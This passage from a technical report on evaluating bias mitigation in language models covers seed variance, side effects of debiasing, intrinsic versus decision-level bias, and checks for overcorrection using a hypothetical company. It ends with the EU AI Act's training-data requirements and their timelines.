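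Training also adds random variation, which these intervals leave out. The table shows its size across Yahia and colleagues' ten Pythia models, which differed only in the random seed that sets the starting values and the data order. The last column multiplies the standard deviation by 1.96 × √2 to show how far apart two such runs could easily be.

| Test | Lowest and highest score | Standard deviation | 95% range for the difference between two runs |
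|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, all pairs | 48.8% to 52.8% | 1.21 | ±3.4 |
| StereoSet, all examples | 56.6% to 59.5% | 0.84 | ±2.3 |
| CrowS-Pairs, physical appearance | 45.8% to 65.3% | 5.91 | ±16.4 |

A two-point gain on CrowS-Pairs from one run is therefore very little evidence that the change worked. The ten models were trained on identical text, yet the scores differ by at least two points in 11 of the 45 pairs of models. On StereoSet, they differ by that much in 6 pairs. CrowS-Pairs scores for physical appearance span more than 19 points, so even a ten-point gain in that category from a single run would be weak evidence.

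If larger models vary as much as these small ones, a developer would need about seven edited runs and seven control runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point effect on CrowS-Pairs. For the BabyLM model, 14 runs would take about 420 GPU hours, less than training BERT once. For models the size of those in *Alignment Pretraining*, 14 runs would take about 280,000 GPU hours. Starting several short runs from one saved version of the model takes less compute. These runs will probably vary less, but the developer has to measure by how much.

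Researchers who run several seeds may also be tempted to report the best one. One of the ten Pythia models scored 50.1% on CrowS-Pairs without any debiasing, where 50% is ideal, but a different seed came closest to 50% on StereoSet. Yahia and colleagues conclude that choosing a seed is unlikely to be a reliable way to reduce bias.

Reporting only the most favourable category causes a similar problem. If a developer tests ten independent categories and the edit has no effect, there is still a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one shows a significant change at the usual 5% level. The developer should choose the main measure before training and report the others alongside it.

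### When reducing one bias worsens another

An edit can also reduce the bias it targets but do harm elsewhere. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested for this in ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They applied four debiasing methods to each model, aiming each method separately at gender, race, religion and profession. They then tested each of the 160 resulting versions on all four kinds of bias, for 640 measurements in total.

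Two of the methods subtract a "bias direction" from the model's internal activations, either at one layer or at five. A third adds a prompt asking for unbiased answers. The fourth, BiasEdit, adjusts a small part of the model's parameters. The researchers measured success with StereoSet's combined score.

The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments. Scores for the other three biases became significantly worse in 31.5% of measurements. Methods aimed at race lowered the average score for race by 1.70 points and the score for profession by 3.20. These figures don't support the paper's concluding claim of harm in "the majority of experimental runs".

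A lower combined score doesn't necessarily mean more stereotyping, because the score also falls when a model gets worse at language. A weaker preference for stereotypes can also look like an improvement when the model has become worse at language. In one BiasEdit run, this preference fell sharply in a category that the method had not targeted, but the language modelling score fell by more than 20%. Small samples also make the results noisier, as the test had only 78 examples about religion and 242 about gender.

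BiasEdit reduced the preference for stereotypes on its target in 72.5% of runs, more often than any other method. But Chand and colleagues trained it on examples from StereoSet and scored it on StereoSet too. The result may therefore overstate how well BiasEdit works on unfamiliar text, which is why the test plan includes the fourth step.

None of the four methods changes the training data. The source removals that Yahia and colleagues studied are closer to a data intervention, and they had mixed effects too. Removing FLAN, a collection of instruction examples, lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score from 56.2% to 55.3% but raised the score for physical appearance. All four removals raised that score and StereoSet's score for religion. Each of these categories has fewer than 80 examples, and the researchers tested only one model per recipe, so chance could explain much of the increase in both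 scores.

Some side effects are unavoidable with companies. If a purchasing agent recommends one supplier from a list, every extra recommendation for Norvane is one fewer for another supplier. The developer should therefore check Norvane's competitors, other firms from its country and firms with similar names, and compare any changes with the control run.

### Whether a better score leads to better decisions

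Intrinsic measures of bias are computed from a model's internal representations or word probabilities, while extrinsic measures are computed from its behavior in a task. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that the two do not correlate (*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, 2021). In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed and colleagues found that debiasing a pretrained model did little to reduce discrimination by the classifier they fine-tuned from it.

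The early results may not apply fully to current models. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) points out that most early studies used static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. Their tasks were also narrow, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. Among later studies, some found weak correlations between intrinsic and extrinsic bias in fine-tuned models, while others found stronger ones when models followed prompts or wrote summaries.

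Part of the disagreement may come from the measurements. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) explains that earlier studies used different metrics for the two kinds of bias, so a low correlation could mean either that the biases were unrelated or that the metrics were unrelated. It used the same metric for both and found that biases in a pretrained model can carry over to prompted tasks.

Better intrinsic measures may also help. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) proposes one whose correlation with a common measure of biased output was close to 1 in two Gemma 2 models. Its correlations with two other output measures ranged from 0.26 to 0.77. These look like rank correlations over only six items, in which case even 0.77 wouldn't be statistically significant.

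*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) gives one reason the two can differ. A model may have a social association that does not determine its answer because stronger legitimate evidence is available. Likewise, in the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, a prior changed the verdict on Norvane only when the document was weak. A benchmark can therefore detect a prior that rarely affects decisions.

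The developer should use the last step of the plan to decide whether the intervention succeeded, and the intrinsic scores to help explain why. The developer needs to test the finished product because, as Kim and colleagues note, debiased models remain vulnerable to bias when they are fine-tuned further.

A realistic test for Norvane would use complete inspection reports and the product's instructions and output format, and count wrong verdicts. If the product searches the web, the developer should repeat the test with search turned on, because a model that judges Norvane fairly from a report alone may change its verdict after retrieving 20 hostile articles.

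### Detecting overcorrection

A model that never finds Norvane guilty would pass any test that used only documents clearing the company. The test therefore needs an equal number of documents that prove an offence. Two statistics from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments under uncertainty, then separate a model's ability to tell the documents apart from its general leaning:

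d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

H is how often the model finds the company guilty after reading an incriminating document, and F is how often it does so after reading a clearing document. The function z converts these shares into positions on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes guilt from innocence better. A negative c means it leans towards guilt, and a positive c means it leans towards innocence. The table gives invented results for Norvane.

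| Model | Finds guilt when the document proves it (H) | Finds guilt when the document clears the company (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 40% | 2.0 | −0.75 |
| Overcorrected | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | +0.70 |
| Improved | 95% | 5% | 3.3 | 0 |

The overcorrected model makes far fewer false accusations, but it misses 40% of real offences, compared with 4% before. Its d′ has hardly changed, so it is no better than the original at distinguishing real offences from innocent conduct, and a bias against accusing has replaced the bias towards it. The improved model makes fewer errors of both kinds. The developer should calculate the same figures for Castor, because either bias is entity bias only if it differs between companies. With 100 documents of each kind, a rate of 60% has a 95% interval of about ±10 points, so detecting small differences requires a larger test.

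Next, the developer should ask about Norvane's record without supplying a document. "Did a court fine Norvane in 2021?" tests whether the model still reports documented misconduct. Asking the same question about a year without a fine tests whether the model answers yes to any accusation. An open question, such as what the company has been fined for, is harder to answer correctly by guessing. The developer should count refusals and vague answers separately, because they can be useless without containing any false claims about Norvane.

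For social groups, the difference-awareness benchmarks test whether a model still recognises true differences. BBQ offers another check, because half of its questions have an answer in the text. A model that always chose "unknown" would get all of those wrong, even though it would get the rest right.

A bias score near zero on BBQ can also come from a model that ignores the question. Yahia and colleagues found that OLMo 2 1B and 7B strongly preferred particular answer letters, even after post-training. BBQ spreads the stereotyped answers about evenly across the letters, so this preference can hide a bias that other tests detect. Counting how often the model picks each letter is an easy way to expose the problem.

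Some uses require a model to know stereotypes. Kim and colleagues argue that a model made oblivious to bias can't identify stereotypes in a text or diagnose biased output. A moderation tool has to recognise that a sentence about lazy Italians is a slur, and a media analyst may want to know which newspapers call Norvane "a serial polluter". The tests should therefore check that the model can describe a reputation as well as disregard it.

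### What to record about the dataset

Other people can check these results only if they know what the developer changed. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* mentions two existing formats for such records, data sheets and data bias profiles. For a change that affects named entities, the record should include:

- the entities and aliases involved, and the outside record that the developer used to judge whether a reputation was accurate;
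- the number of passages deleted, rewritten or added, their sources, and a sample from before and after;
- the classifiers and rewriting models, with their versions, prompts and thresholds;
- the control data, the random seeds and every test result, including those that got worse;
- who requested the change, and who decided the disputed cases.

The last item would let a reader find out, for example, whether Norvane's lawyers had asked for the change.

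### What the EU AI Act requires

For some systems, European law will make part of this record compulsory. The AI Act's rule on training data, as amended in July 2026 and quoted on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires developers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. They must also address where the data came from, how they prepared it, what they assume it measures and what it lacks.

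Prejudice against a company would seldom fall under these rules on bias. A hiring tool that marked down graduates of Ecuadorian universities might fall under them if the effect amounted to discrimination by ethnic origin. Article 10 also requires data to be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A developer who swapped company names and created false reports of fines would struggle to meet that requirement.

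Article 10 applies only to high-risk systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems that form part of regulated products such as medical devices. A general-purpose language model is not high-risk merely because somebody could use it to screen job applicants. But if a company builds a high-risk system on another developer's model, the two must agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply.

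The obligations have not yet taken effect. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, generally exempts high-risk systems on the market before the rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

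The amendment also allows developers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct such biases. This is allowed only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and developers must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The permission also covers AI systems and models that are not high-risk, but it doesn't require their developers to look for bias.

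Article 10 doesn't require a particular test or set an acceptable level of bias. Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail, but by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards requested for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.
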